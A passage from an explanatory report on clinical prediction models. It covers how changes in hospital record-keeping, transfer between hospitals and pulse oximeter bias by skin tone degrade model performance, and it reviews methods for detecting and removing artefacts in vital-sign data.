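|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
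| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Recurrent network built for gaps (GRU-D) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

With raw fields, every model deteriorated sharply in 2008. A forest trained on the old records uses splits such as "is field 211 above 120?". Field 211 is empty for every new patient, so they all go to the same side. Heart rate is now in field 220045, which no tree uses because it was empty throughout training. The missing-value indicators also mislead the model, because they show the heart rate as unmeasured.

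Yearly retraining didn't solve the problem quickly. The hospital contributed roughly 2,000 stays and 150 deaths a year, few examples for learning what a new set of fields meant. Only the GRU-D network began to recover, after about two years of new data.

Splitting patients at random hides most of this. The random forest with raw fields scored 0.82 when the researchers mixed all the years, but averaged 0.76 when they trained it on earlier years and tested it on later ones. With grouped fields, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85. Purushotham and colleagues found that a deep network did as well on raw inputs as on processed ones, but they did not separate the years, so their finding may not hold for later data.

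### What grouping adds

Experts grouped the fields by listing all the codes that stand for the same quantity. A program then converted the values to a common unit and averaged them. Codes 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate". Three old codes and one new one became "white blood cell count", and finger-prick, serum and whole-blood glucose became one value. This reduced the 181 fields to 68 and the share of empty cells from over 90 percent to 78 percent.

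Grouping is a form of preprocessing that supplies knowledge a model can hardly get from raw fields, where each code is an arbitrary label. The old and new codes for heart rate were used in different periods, so the training data contain no patient with readings under both codes, from which a model could learn that they are equivalent. A model that turns raw entries into tokens has the same weakness, because a new code produces tokens that were not in its training data. Deasy and colleagues tested their token model on the public MIMIC-III data, where the hidden dates prevent a test on future years.

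The raw and grouped models used data from the same patients and years, so the large difference between their drops in performance must come mainly from how the hospital recorded the data. The remaining drop of 0.06 may reflect changes in patients and treatment, or chance. But part of the benefit of grouping is unrelated to the switch. Grouping improved logistic regression from 0.71 to 0.85 even when the researchers mixed the years, probably because the model had fewer and fuller columns to learn from.

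Grouping also discards information. A finger-prick glucose is less precise than a laboratory one, and the choice of a quick test can be informative about the patient. The lists take a lot of work to make, and Nestor and colleagues note that theirs apply only to MIMIC. They tried two automatic substitutes. Compressing the raw inputs into 68 statistical components generally gave worse results than using the raw fields. Matching the fields' written descriptions to a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and the GRU-D network somewhat, but not the random forest or the other network.

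Smaller changes in recording happen without a new system. In 2004, the Boston hospital suddenly began to record one blood pressure field much more often. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that models trained on diagnosis codes did worse from 2020 onwards, after new codes were introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the disease itself was also new.

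### The same model in another hospital

A hospital that buys a finished model faces the Boston problem from the first day, because its records never matched the training data. Lasko and colleagues note that two hospitals may use different codes for equivalent laboratory tests even when both use LOINC, an international coding system. The definition of the outcome can also differ. Epic's sepsis model scored worse in an outside evaluation partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully. The first program that calculated the probability of a disease from a patient's symptoms, built by Homer Warner in 1961, also failed on data from elsewhere.

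Sun measured how much AUROC the delirium, sepsis and kidney injury models from the three German hospitals lost when they were applied to another hospital's data. In live use at their own hospitals, the models had nearly matched their results on stored data. The prediction service had logged every request with all its inputs, so Sun could replay one hospital's live requests through the other two hospitals' models without installing them there. The average AUROC at discharge fell from 0.942 to 0.863. Some models lost little, such as the delirium model from a specialised heart and diabetes centre, which scored 0.944 at the centre and 0.912 at a hospital in Stuttgart. The AUROC of the centre's kidney injury model fell by 0.205 at the same Stuttgart hospital.

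All three hospitals used the same program to prepare their data, so a shared format did not prevent the loss. But the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from differences in recording. A heart centre treats different patients from a general hospital, and the outcomes were diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, which depend on each hospital's coding habits. The experiment also compares a model's score on patients from its own hospital with its score on patients from another, who may be harder to predict. The test for sepsis was fairer because both models ran on the same live data from the heart centre, and the centre's own model was more useful than Stuttgart's.

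A more recent test had a better result. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, summarises a *JAMA Network Open* study in which researchers took a delirium model from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and ran it live at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining. The model uses nurses' and doctors' notes as well as structured data. Its AUROC was 0.91 at Morningside and 0.94 at its home hospital, although the Morningside patients were older (median age 76 compared with 73). About one in four patients it flagged at Morningside had delirium.

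This is weak evidence about changes in recording, because the two hospitals belong to the same health system and may well share software, forms and writing habits. The alerts also influenced the outcome. Staff detected delirium in 9.2 percent of Morningside patients before the model went live and 19.6 percent afterwards. According to an earlier paper on the home hospital, *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, staff used the model to choose which patients to screen repeatedly. This can raise the measured AUROC, as with the alerts at the German hospitals.

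### Stable ranking, more alerts

Changes in recording can also be too gradual to show up in the AUROC. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed models for the same three conditions at two of the German hospitals, the heart centre and a general hospital in Nürtingen. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on stored records up to 2021, without retraining.

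The records had changed over that time. Drug data began only in 2016 at Nürtingen and in 2018 at the heart centre. Recorded delirium at the heart centre had risen as staff made more effort to recognise it. The researchers dropped all the centre's records from before 2017 because many cases in them were probably unlabelled. The next table shows the first and last test years at Nürtingen.

| Condition | Patients with the condition, 2018 and 2021 | Patients with an alert, 2018 and 2021 | AUROC, 2018 and 2021 |
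|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 14.6% and 17.6% | 22.4% and 26.6% | 0.905 and 0.907 |
| Delirium | 2.2% and 2.6% | 10.8% and 15.4% | 0.976 and 0.962 |
| Sepsis | 1.7% and 1.7% | 11.9% and 17.2% | 0.963 and 0.956 |

None of the changes in AUROC was statistically significant, but sepsis alerts rose by 45 percent while sepsis stayed equally common. Even if the model had caught every case, at most 14 percent of the alerts could have been correct in 2018 and 10 percent in 2021. The alert threshold for sepsis was a predicted risk of only about 2.7 percent, so a small upward drift in the predictions puts many more patients above it.

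Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the rise in alerts is linked to patient records becoming longer, with more observations in each. That can't be the whole explanation, because records also grew at the heart centre, where alerts stayed level.

In their final check, the researchers found no loss of clinical usefulness. They measured it by net benefit, which counts the correct alerts and subtracts the false ones, weighted by the odds at the alert threshold. At a threshold of 2.7 percent, a false alert counts about one thirty-sixth as much as a correct one. The 53 extra false sepsis alerts per 1,000 patients therefore count as no more than 1.5 missed cases. Nurses who answer the alerts might weigh them differently.

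Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect this is because sepsis and delirium were labelled from discharge codes, which change with coding policy, whereas kidney injury was determined from laboratory values by a fixed rule. They also tested whether the larger number of kidney injury cases explained the stability, but the model stayed calibrated when they reduced the sample and the share of cases. An outcome derived from a measurement may therefore be a safer choice than one coded by a clerk, provided the measurement doesn't change.

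### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much of each the pulsing blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light. Measuring saturation in a sample of arterial blood is more accurate, but staff take these samples far less often.

Oximeters read slightly too high on average, and the error differs by race. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) reports an average overestimate of 1.71 percentage points for all patients, 2.60 for Black patients and 2.47 for Asian patients. The gap between groups was wider at lower readings, where accuracy matters most.

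The danger is hidden hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter reading is reassuring but arterial saturation is low. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) defines it as a reading of at least 90 percent when the arterial value is below 90. It occurred in 6.6 percent of observations in people with light skin, 6.2 percent with medium skin and 18.9 percent with dark skin. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports rates of 9.6 percent for Black patients and 5.8 percent for White patients. Studies define hidden hypoxaemia differently, so their percentages are not comparable, but *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* found a higher rate in Black patients in nearly all the research it covered.

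The error carries over into any score that uses the reading. The British early warning score NEWS2 gives 3 points for a saturation of 91 percent or less, 2 points for 92 or 93, and 1 point for 94 or 95. Suppose two patients have an arterial saturation of 91 percent. If the oximeter overestimates the first patient's saturation by the general average of 1.71 percentage points, it shows 93 and the patient gets 2 points. If it overestimates the second patient's by the average for Black patients, it shows 94 and the patient gets 1 point.

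Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, studied hidden hypoxaemia and its consequences in five American databases. It affected 6.8 percent of Black and 6.0 percent of Hispanic patients, compared with 4.9 percent of White and 4.8 percent of Asian patients. Patients with hidden hypoxaemia had similar organ-failure scores to other patients at the time, but later had more organ failure and died more often. The study cannot prove that the false readings caused the deaths.

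Some severity scores need the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, which researchers estimate from the oximeter's saturation reading when they have no blood sample. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested several ways to make this estimate. The best model's typical error was 88.7 mmHg for Black patients and 84.6 mmHg for White patients. These errors are about as large as a normal oxygen pressure, because saturation stays near 100 percent while the pressure in a patient on extra oxygen can rise several-fold. The difference between the groups here is small compared with the error in either group.

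Leaving race out of a model's inputs doesn't remove the problem. *Bias in vital signs?* describes models that predicted patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Their AUROC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with arterial readings. A prediction model could use this information about ethnicity to partly correct for the error, or it could learn other differences in care that go with ethnicity. If the outcome is low oxygen as measured by the oximeter, the cases the oximeter misses are also missing from the labels, and the model will look equally accurate in all groups. None of these studies measured how many of a working hospital model's predictions change because of the error.

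### What regulators ask of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with varied skin tones, but did not require it. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, an analysis of the FDA's clearance documents found that only 25 percent of the summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1 percent before the recommendation.

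The FDA first warned about the problem in 2021, according to the news site Healthcare Dive, and proposed stricter advice in January 2025. The proposal asks for more participants, a standard scale of skin tones, and data from both laboratory tests and ordinary care, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Labels could prominently state that a device performs comparably across skin tones. But the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft marked as not for implementation, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers.

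Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports on a newly cleared clip with a stated error of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones. Even an improved sensor is a change of device for a model trained on the old readings, which has learned that a displayed 93 percent often means a lower true value. If the new clip is accurate, the model will overestimate the risk at that reading, especially for patients whose oxygen saturation the old sensor overestimated most.

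### Mapping, recalibration and local training

Mapping to common concepts, as in the Boston experiment, is the only usual remedy that can work on the day of a switch, because it needs no outcomes from the new system. It also helps when a model moves between hospitals. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a model whose codes did not match the new site's in over 20 percent of cases. After the researchers aligned the codes, the model needed only a few local examples to predict new diagnoses well. But somebody has to check the mapping. Sun cites research that found safety risks from inaccurate translations into LOINC.

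Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. In Platt scaling, which Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used, a program fits two numbers, a and b, to recent patients with known outcomes:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If a badly zeroed transducer adds 0.4 to everyone's log-odds, a = −0.4 and b = 1 correct the predictions. If new readings are noisier and the calibration slope falls to 0.8, most of the correction comes from setting b = 0.8. Estimating these two numbers takes far fewer patients than fitting a full model. But recalibration with a positive b keeps the patients in the same order, so it could not have restored the ranking that the Boston models lost with their heart rates. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues therefore suggest recalibrating when only the calibration drifts, and retraining when the ranking or the usefulness declines.

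Local training gives the best results where there are enough data. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) moved a model for treatment decisions between hospital datasets in both directions. Models trained from scratch on the new site's data did best, followed by fine-tuned versions of the old model and then the unadapted model. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) tested a model from New York at Stanford, where many codes differed. It made competitive predictions without local examples, but the researchers still recommend local training if the data allow it. Sun favours selling hospitals the same training program and letting each one produce its own model.

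A hospital can also test locally whether to update an existing model or train a new one. In *External Validation of a Machine Learning Based Delirium Prediction Software* (2022), researchers updated a program's existing models for an outside hospital, trained others on that hospital's records, and ran the best ones on its wards for a month.

Lasko and colleagues discuss training a model on data from many hospitals and keeping only the patterns that hold in all of them. They doubt that this will work well for clinical data, because so many useful patterns are local that removing them could ruin the model. They observe that adding a new hospital's data to the training set restores accuracy there, but that the model may again be close to random at a third hospital.

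None of these remedies corrects the oximeter. Mapping can make the problem worse, because it puts readings from the old and new clips under the same "oxygen saturation" label and so hides the change of device. Recalibrating with a single a and b for the whole hospital mostly fits the largest group of patients. Separate corrections by race would remove each group's average error but not the scatter around it, which had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points among both Black and White children. If the errors are normally distributed, about one corrected reading in six would still be at least 5 points too high. Retraining can't recover a saturation that the sensor never measured correctly, so the only remedies for the individual patient are a better sensor or an arterial sample.

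## How are artefacts found and removed automatically?

A program can look for intermittent artefacts by comparing a reading with fixed limits, neighbouring readings, another sensor or examples that experts have labelled. Errors that affect every reading, such as an oximeter that always reads too high, are harder to catch, and no filter can remove them.

### Limits, jumps and fragments

Before Shah and colleagues counted low-pressure events in children on ECMO, a program cleaned the mean arterial pressures, which arrived every 5 seconds. It applied these rules in order:

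- The range rule deletes values below 20 or above 180 mmHg.
- The jump rule deletes a change of more than 10 mmHg within 5 seconds if the new level lasts less than 300 seconds. Such jumps often occur when staff open the arterial line to draw blood.
- The fragment rule deletes a run of readings shorter than 200 seconds if data are missing on both sides of it.

The next table applies the rules to an invented patient whose mean pressure is otherwise steady at 60 mmHg.

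| Time | What happens | Recorded mean pressure | Filter | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A nurse flushes the line | 290 for 15 seconds | Deletes (range) | Yes |
| 10:10 | A nurse draws blood | 150 for 90 seconds | Deletes (jump) | Yes |
| 10:20 | Dangerous heart rhythm, which doctors stop | 35 for 3 minutes | Deletes (jump) | No |
| 10:40 | The rhythm returns | 35 for 8 minutes | Keeps | Yes |
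| 11:00 | Internal bleeding | Falls by 2 every 5 seconds, to 30 | Keeps | Yes |
| 11:30 | Staff raise the bed by 20 cm but not the sensor | 75 for an hour | Keeps | No |

The jump rule can't distinguish the blood draw from the three-minute collapse, because it depends only on the size and length of the change. Shah and colleagues therefore could not have counted an abrupt collapse that lasted three or four minutes among their low-pressure events. The range rule can also remove real events, because mean pressure can drop below 20 mmHg in a cardiac arrest and the rule deletes those readings however long the arrest lasts.

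One rule's deletions can also cause another rule to delete good readings. If the nurse opens the line again two and a half minutes after the blood draw, the jump rule deletes both disturbances. If the fragment rule counts deleted values as missing, it then deletes the 150 seconds of good readings between them.

Another simple rule uses the height of the pulse. The brain-haemorrhage study *Predicting outcome after aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage by exploitation of signal complexity* used wider limits of 0 to 300 mmHg, but also removed stretches in which the systolic and diastolic pressures were less than 15 mmHg apart. This catches many blocked lines, but it would work badly for patients on ECMO or a mechanical heart pump, because the machine's steady flow can flatten a real pulse. The researchers still manually removed line failures in which the pulse shrank gradually until someone flushed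 the line.

### Downtime and spikes in dialysis pressures

Some devices record their own operating state, which makes part of the cleaning much easier. In *Rolling Day-Wise Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Patients With AKI on CRRT*, Pranto, Yang and colleagues (2026) used four pressures logged every minute by machines that continuously filter the blood of patients with kidney failure. They wanted to predict from one day's data whether a patient would die on the day after next.

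The largest problem was that the log keeps running when hospitals move these machines between patients. The program kept only the minutes between the charted start of a patient's treatment and 12 hours after its charted end, to allow for late charting. That removed 13.5 percent of the data. As written, the rule would still keep minutes from another patient if staff connected that patient within those 12 hours.

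The program removed a further 1.8 percent of minutes because the machine was not treating anyone. A run time of zero means staff were still preparing the machine, and a fluid counter that has stopped rising means the treatment has paused. The pressure readings in those minutes are accurate but have nothing to do with the patient.

To remove brief spikes, the program divided each signal into 40-minute windows and replaced any value more than two standard deviations from the window's mean with an average of its neighbours. To choose these settings, Pranto and colleagues removed the spikes from 15 three-hour recordings by hand and inserted artificial ones into 5 percent of the values, so they knew where the spikes were. They then tried many combinations of settings, and the best had an F1 score of 0.85.

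The weakness of this rule is that an artefact inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. If m of the 40 values are at the same wrong level and the others are constant, the distance of each wrong value from the mean, in standard deviations, is

√((40 − m) / m)

A one-minute spike can lie at most 6.2 standard deviations from the mean, a four-minute fault at most 3, and an eight-minute fault exactly 2. The rule changes only values more than two standard deviations from the mean, so it misses faults lasting eight minutes or longer, however extreme the readings. It also alters good data, because about one value in 22 lies beyond that limit in normally distributed noise. All the cleaning steps together raised the AUROC from 0.737 to 0.766, but with only 62 deaths in the test data the uncertainty was about 0.06 either way.

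### Signal quality and agreement between sensors

A signal quality index scores how physiologically reasonable a stretch of signal looks, and a program discards stretches that score too low. The index in *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models* combines a measure of how normal the pressure wave's shape is with a measure of noise. The researchers developed it on more than 6,000 hours of recordings from 437 patients, with the heart's electrical signal (ECG) recorded at the same time.

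The second signal helps because a fault usually affects one sensor at a time. If an ECG electrode comes loose, the monitor indicates that the heart has stopped, but a normal pulse in the arterial line shows that it hasn't. Anaesthetists routinely make this comparison.

A program that applies the same logic can discard real readings or keep artefacts. In some cardiac arrests the heart's electrical activity continues but the heart no longer pumps. The ECG then shows a normal rate while the arterial pressure collapses, and a program that expects the two signals to agree may discard the pressure. Two sensors can also be wrong at the same time. An inflating blood pressure cuff cuts off the pulse to an arterial line in the same arm and to an oximeter on that hand. In *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine*, a cuff inflating during arterial-line measurement caused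 68 of the 349 artefacts that observers noted.

*Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals* (Bergmann, Vakitbilir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 73 studies of such methods. The table shows six methods for data without the full pressure wave. Sensitivity is the share of artefacts a method caught, and specificity is the share of good values it left alone. The last column assumes 2 percent of values are artefacts, roughly the share of anaesthesia readings with at least 30 seconds of disturbance.

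| Method and patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Good values deleted per 10 artefacts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, statistical deviation and agreement with heart rate, premature babies | 94.2% | 80.0% | 104 |
| Limits and deviation, surgery | 87.0% | 99.4% | 3 |
| The same method after tuning, critically ill patients | 96.6% | 98.7% | 6 |
| Decision tree with several signals, intensive care | 57.7% | 99.9% | 1 |
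| Support vector machine, surgery | 52.1% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Network without labels, children's intensive care | 81.0% | 88.4% | 70 |

A method with 94 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity would remove most artefacts but also a fifth of the good data. Premature babies may have more artefacts than the 2 percent assumed here, in which case good data would make up a smaller share of what the method removes.

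Performance also tends to fall on new patients. When another team tried the method from the first row on patients recovering from heart surgery, it caught 77 percent of the artefacts, and 64 percent of the values it flagged were artefacts. A comparison of five methods on 53 surgical and 53 intensive care patients found no overall winner. The best of them caught 74.9 percent of artefacts in arterial-line pressures but only 42.9 percent in cuff pressures. Bergmann and colleagues conclude that the studies differ too much in patients, devices and sampling rates to identify a leading method.

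### Sorting alerts into real and artefact

A program can check only the readings that would set off an alert, instead of every reading. Hravnak, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Machine learning can classify vital sign alerts as real or artifact*, did this with eight weeks of data from a 24-bed step-down unit, a ward for patients who need more monitoring than usual but not intensive care. The monitors recorded a value every 20 seconds. An alert meant that a vital sign had been outside its limits, for example an oxygen saturation below 85 percent, for at least 80 percent of a five-minute window.

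A committee of four experts judged 631 of the 1,582 alerts. A random forest then learned to separate real alerts from artefacts using three minutes of data. For each test, the researchers trained it on all the other labelled alerts.

| Vital sign | Real alerts | Artefacts | AUROC when the value first crosses its limit | AUROC 3 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 132 | 25 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
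| Oxygen saturation | 181 | 93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Blood pressure | 45 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The remaining 115 alerts were either heart-rate alerts, which were too few to analyse, or alerts the committee couldn't classify. The scores exclude the unclassified alerts, although a live system would have to handle them. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because the forest could have been trained on other alerts from the patient it was being tested on.

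Waiting three minutes improved the results, most of all for breathing rate. The wait need not delay the alert, because under the 80 percent rule a vital sign has to stay outside its limits for about four minutes before the alert sounds, and the program already has the extra data by then.

The same group later tested a random forest on 2,057 admissions. *Machine learning can reduce rate of monitor alarms* (Hravnak, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the model removed 94 percent of the time that artefact alarms lasted, which cut total alarm time by 31 percent. These figures imply that artefacts caused about a third of the alarm time. Both measures count only artefact alarms, so a hospital would still need to know how many real alarms the filter would silence before using it.

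*Semi automated adjudication of vital sign alerts in step-down units* (Fiterau, Dubrawski and colleagues, 2015) tested software meant to reduce the work of labelling alerts. The software selected and plotted a few informative statistics for each alert. Two experts judged 40 alerts from the plots alone and then checked them against the full charts. They classified 23 correctly from the plots, needed the chart for five, got two wrong and disagreed with each other on ten. Because the experts disagreed on a quarter of the alerts, a detector trained on their labels can't be much more certain than they were.

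Labels made afterwards from stored data are worse still. The reviewer in the anaesthesia study found 23 of the 56 artefacts caused by a sensor at the wrong height, but only three of the 136 caused by movement or sensor trouble. The commentary *What is new in hemodynamic monitoring and management?* calls the problem "unsolvable" for large stored datasets, since most don't record what was happening around the patient.

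### Networks that rebuild the wave

One way to avoid labels is to teach a network what ordinary waves look like. In *Generalised Label-free Artefact Cleaning for Real-time Medical Pulsatile Time Series*, Chen, Olakorede and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on 180,000 ten-second stretches of arterial pressure from 150 patients with brain injuries in Cambridge, after removing the most extreme values with simple rules.

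The network compresses each stretch of about 1,200 numbers into 20, then tries to rebuild the wave from those. Twenty numbers are enough to describe an ordinary pulse, so a clean wave comes out almost unchanged. A blood draw produces an odd shape that takes more than 20 numbers to describe, so the rebuilt wave differs clearly from the original. The program flags stretches with a large difference as artefacts.

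An earlier version of the method, trained on one patient at a time, often failed on other patients. Its accuracy never exceeded 60 percent for one of the ten test patients. The network trained on 150 patients reached at least 90 percent for all ten. On five patients from MIMIC-III, who had different illnesses and whose data were sampled at a slightly different rate, the accuracy was 95.6 percent, with a sensitivity of 94.3 percent and a specificity of 97.2 percent.

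Those three figures are consistent only if about half of the MIMIC-III test stretches were artefacts. If only 2 percent were, the network would catch 189 of the 200 artefacts in every 10,000 stretches but also flag about 274 clean stretches. It could still be useful, because monitors record so much data that losing 3 percent of the clean stretches may do little harm. The harm would be greater if those stretches came from the same few patients. A network that has learned to rebuild ordinary waves may also rebuild a rare heart rhythm poorly and flag it as an artefact, and five patients are too few to test this.

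Cleaning reduced the number of pulses that counted as high blood pressure in the five patients by 22 percent, from 2,134 to 1,661. This suggests that artefacts can inflate such a count, although nobody checked whether all 473 deleted pulses were false.

### The Swiss warning systems

A developer can also reduce artefacts by choosing different inputs. The Swiss research group that built a warning system for circulatory failure from Bern's HiRID data later built one for respiratory failure, which Hüser, Lyu and colleagues describe in *RMS*. Both systems use five-minute time steps. The circulatory system relied heavily on occasional measurements such as lactate, whereas the respiratory one mainly uses oxygen saturation and ventilator data, which devices record automatically. This avoids typing errors and makes the model depend less on when staff order tests, but more on the finger clip that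 measures oxygen saturation.

The clip also affects the outcome. The researchers divided the oxygen pressure in arterial blood by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and defined respiratory failure as a ratio below 200 mmHg. A patient with a pressure of 80 mmHg on 50 percent oxygen has a ratio of 160, which counts as failure. Blood samples are rare, so another model estimates the pressure between samples, mainly from the clip's saturation reading. A loose clip that filtering misses can therefore produce both a false input and a false episode of respiratory failure in the labels.

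An artefact could also delay later warnings, because the respiratory alarm system stays silent for four hours after each alarm. If a loose clip triggered an alarm at 02:00, the system could not warn of a real deterioration until 06:00. The team cleaned the data before training and published its preprocessing code, so other hospitals can at least run the same steps.

### Moving a record to the nearest possible one

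The filters described so far delete suspicious values or replace them with an average. In *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling*, Arora, Mortagy and colleagues (2023) instead correct them using medical knowledge. Three physicians wrote down constraints on what is physically possible for an ICU patient. These include limits on single values, such as a heart rate of 30 to 200, and limits on how fast a value can change. Other constraints link measurements. For example, if bicarbonate is below 10, the base excess (another measure of the blood's acidity) can't be above 0.

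The program treats six hours of a patient's data as one point in a space with many dimensions and moves it to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints, a step called projection. If the diastolic pressure is missing, the program first fills in 70 mmHg, the middle of the normal range. If the recorded mean pressure is 50 mmHg, that value is impossible, because the diastolic pressure can't be higher than the mean, so the projection changes the values until they satisfy the constraints.

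A further step compares the corrected record with a stricter set of constraints that describes a healthy person, such as a heart rate of 60 to 90. For each variable, the program calculates the distance

distance = √(Σ (corrected value − nearest healthy value)²)

over the six hours. The model receives this distance as an extra input. It measures how ill the patient appears after the correction, and not how far the correction moved the record.

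Suppose a patient's hourly heart rates are 88, 92, 100, 110, 118 and 95, but a nurse types 1,000 instead of 100. The distance is 36 with the true values and 911 with the uncorrected error. The upper limit of 200 replaces the 1,000 with 200, which brings the distance down to 115. This example leaves out the program's initial rescaling and its limits on the rate of change, which would reduce the distance further. The correction removes most of the error, but the patient still looks much sicker than he is. The upper limit also helps with real extremes, because a true heart rate of 230 becomes 200 and still looks alarming, whereas a filter that deletes values would leave a gap.

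When two values conflict, the method cannot identify which one is wrong. All constraints carry equal weight, and replacing a record with the nearest possible one may change a correct measurement to fit a false one. Arora and colleagues suggest giving less weight to variables that are often wrong.

They tested the method on public data from 40,336 ICU patients, of whom 2,932 developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task was to predict sepsis six hours before it began. They used their own model and one that another team had published for the same data. The table gives the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.02 here.

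| Data given to the model | Own model: AUROC | Own model: AUPRC | Published model: AUROC | Published model: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled, no correction | 0.785 | 0.176 | 0.894 | 0.193 |
| Corrected | 0.882 | 0.684 | 0.903 | 0.355 |
| Corrected, with distances from healthy values | 0.907 | 0.707 | 0.905 | 0.357 |

The 15 percent improvement in AUROC reported in the abstract is a gain of 0.12 over a weak baseline. The gain over the stronger published model was 0.011. The AUPRC still nearly doubled, so the method may well reduce false alarms.

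Some of the improvement probably has little to do with correcting errors, because the correction step also adjusts filled-in values and so is partly a better way of filling gaps. A widely used statistical method for filling gaps raised the AUROC of the paper's own model from 0.785 to 0.833 by itself, half the gain from the correction step.

The precision figures also need caution. Arora and colleagues report that half of the uncorrected model's alarms were correct. But with its reported sensitivity of 44.5 percent and specificity of 94.9 percent, and with sepsis in 2 percent of the six-hour periods, only about 16 percent of alarms would be correct. Either the test data contained far more sepsis than the full dataset or one of the figures is wrong. The method has also been tried on only one dataset.

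### Artefacts that record care

The invented example of a collapse at 10:20 shows how a filter can delete the readings from a real emergency. Deleting a false reading can also lose useful information, because many artefacts happen while somebody is treating the patient.

Nagaraj, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Needles in Needle Stacks*, looked for the disturbances that Shah and colleagues' jump rule removes. When a nurse opens a line to take blood or give a drug, the pressure at the sensor builds up and then drops, leaving a mark shaped like a shark's fin in the recording. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, an observer at the bedside noted when staff opened lines and matched each occasion to its mark. They trained a neural network to tell these marks from other artefacts, such as those caused by movement.

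The detector has run live in the unit, and between November 2023 and February 2024 it counted over 25,000 line openings in more than 400 patients. In one 24-hour period, staff opened one patient's line 43 times and another's once. Each opening carries a risk of infection, and nurses don't record all of them, so the count is useful in its own right. It also partly reflects how much attention a patient needs. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest using it as an input for models that predict death, but they did not test this. The idea is plausible because the time of a test order can predict death better than the test result.

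The live counts are uncertain. The paper reports about 1,900 openings for January 2024, which is hard to reconcile with 25,000 in about four months. The team was also still comparing the detector's results with what observers saw.

Tests on stored data can also overstate how well a detector works if they use only selected windows. With 100-second windows, the arterial-line detector found 92.4 percent of openings in a test set of separate, selected windows, but 17.4 percent in a continuous recording from one bed. With 30-second windows, it found 99.2 and 95.6 percent, respectively. Nagaraj and colleagues think that a short disturbance takes up too little of a long window to stand out. If they had tested only on the selected windows, they might have put the 100-second version into service.

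After detecting an artefact, a program can remove the false value and still keep the information it gives about care. When somebody opens a line to draw blood, for example, the program can delete the false pressure of 150 mmHg and store "line opened at 10:10" as a separate event for the model to use.

### Which filters can run live?

Researchers who clean stored records can use the readings that came after a suspicious value, but on the ward those readings don't exist yet. The table shows how much later data each method needs to assess a reading.

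| Method | Wait |
|---|---|
| Plausibility range | None |
| Network that rebuilds the wave | Up to 10 seconds |
| Line-opening detector, 60-second windows | About a minute and a half |
| Random forest for step-down alerts | 0 to 3 minutes |
| Fragment rule | Up to 200 seconds |
| Jump rule | Up to 5 minutes |
| Detectors in the anaesthesia study | 5 minutes |
| Spike rule for dialysis pressures | Up to 40 minutes |
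| Moving the record to the nearest possible one | Up to 3 hours |

Delays in live use come from the design of the methods, and rarely from computing time. In a simulated live stream, Chen and colleagues' network took 39 milliseconds to process each ten-second stretch on an ordinary processor. The anaesthesia detectors compared each reading with the five before it and the five after it, at one reading per minute, so they would have to wait five minutes to assess a reading. Arora and colleagues' program has to wait until a six-hour period is complete, and a new one is complete every three hours. Shorter periods would reduce the delay but contain less of the trend.

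Few researchers have tested whether their filters work live. Bergmann and colleagues found that most studies of blood pressure artefacts did not mention real-time use. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier review that reached much the same conclusion about artefact detection across critical care.

When the jump rule runs live and blood pressure drops from 60 to 35 mmHg, the program can't determine for five minutes whether the drop will last. If it holds the new value back and repeats the old one, the model receives stable readings even if the patient is collapsing. If it passes the value on at once, the model also receives the artefact from every blood draw. For a drop in pressure, passing the value on marked "not yet confirmed" is safer, because a false alarm does less harm than a five-minute delay. Whichever version a hospital uses, the researchers should run the same one over the training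 data, judging each reading only by the data that had arrived by then.

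## What protects a model in use from bad inputs, and how is that tested?

An artefact filter misses some false readings and leaves gaps where it deletes others. A hospital therefore needs further safeguards between the live feed and the alerts nurses see, and it needs to test them before patients depend on them.

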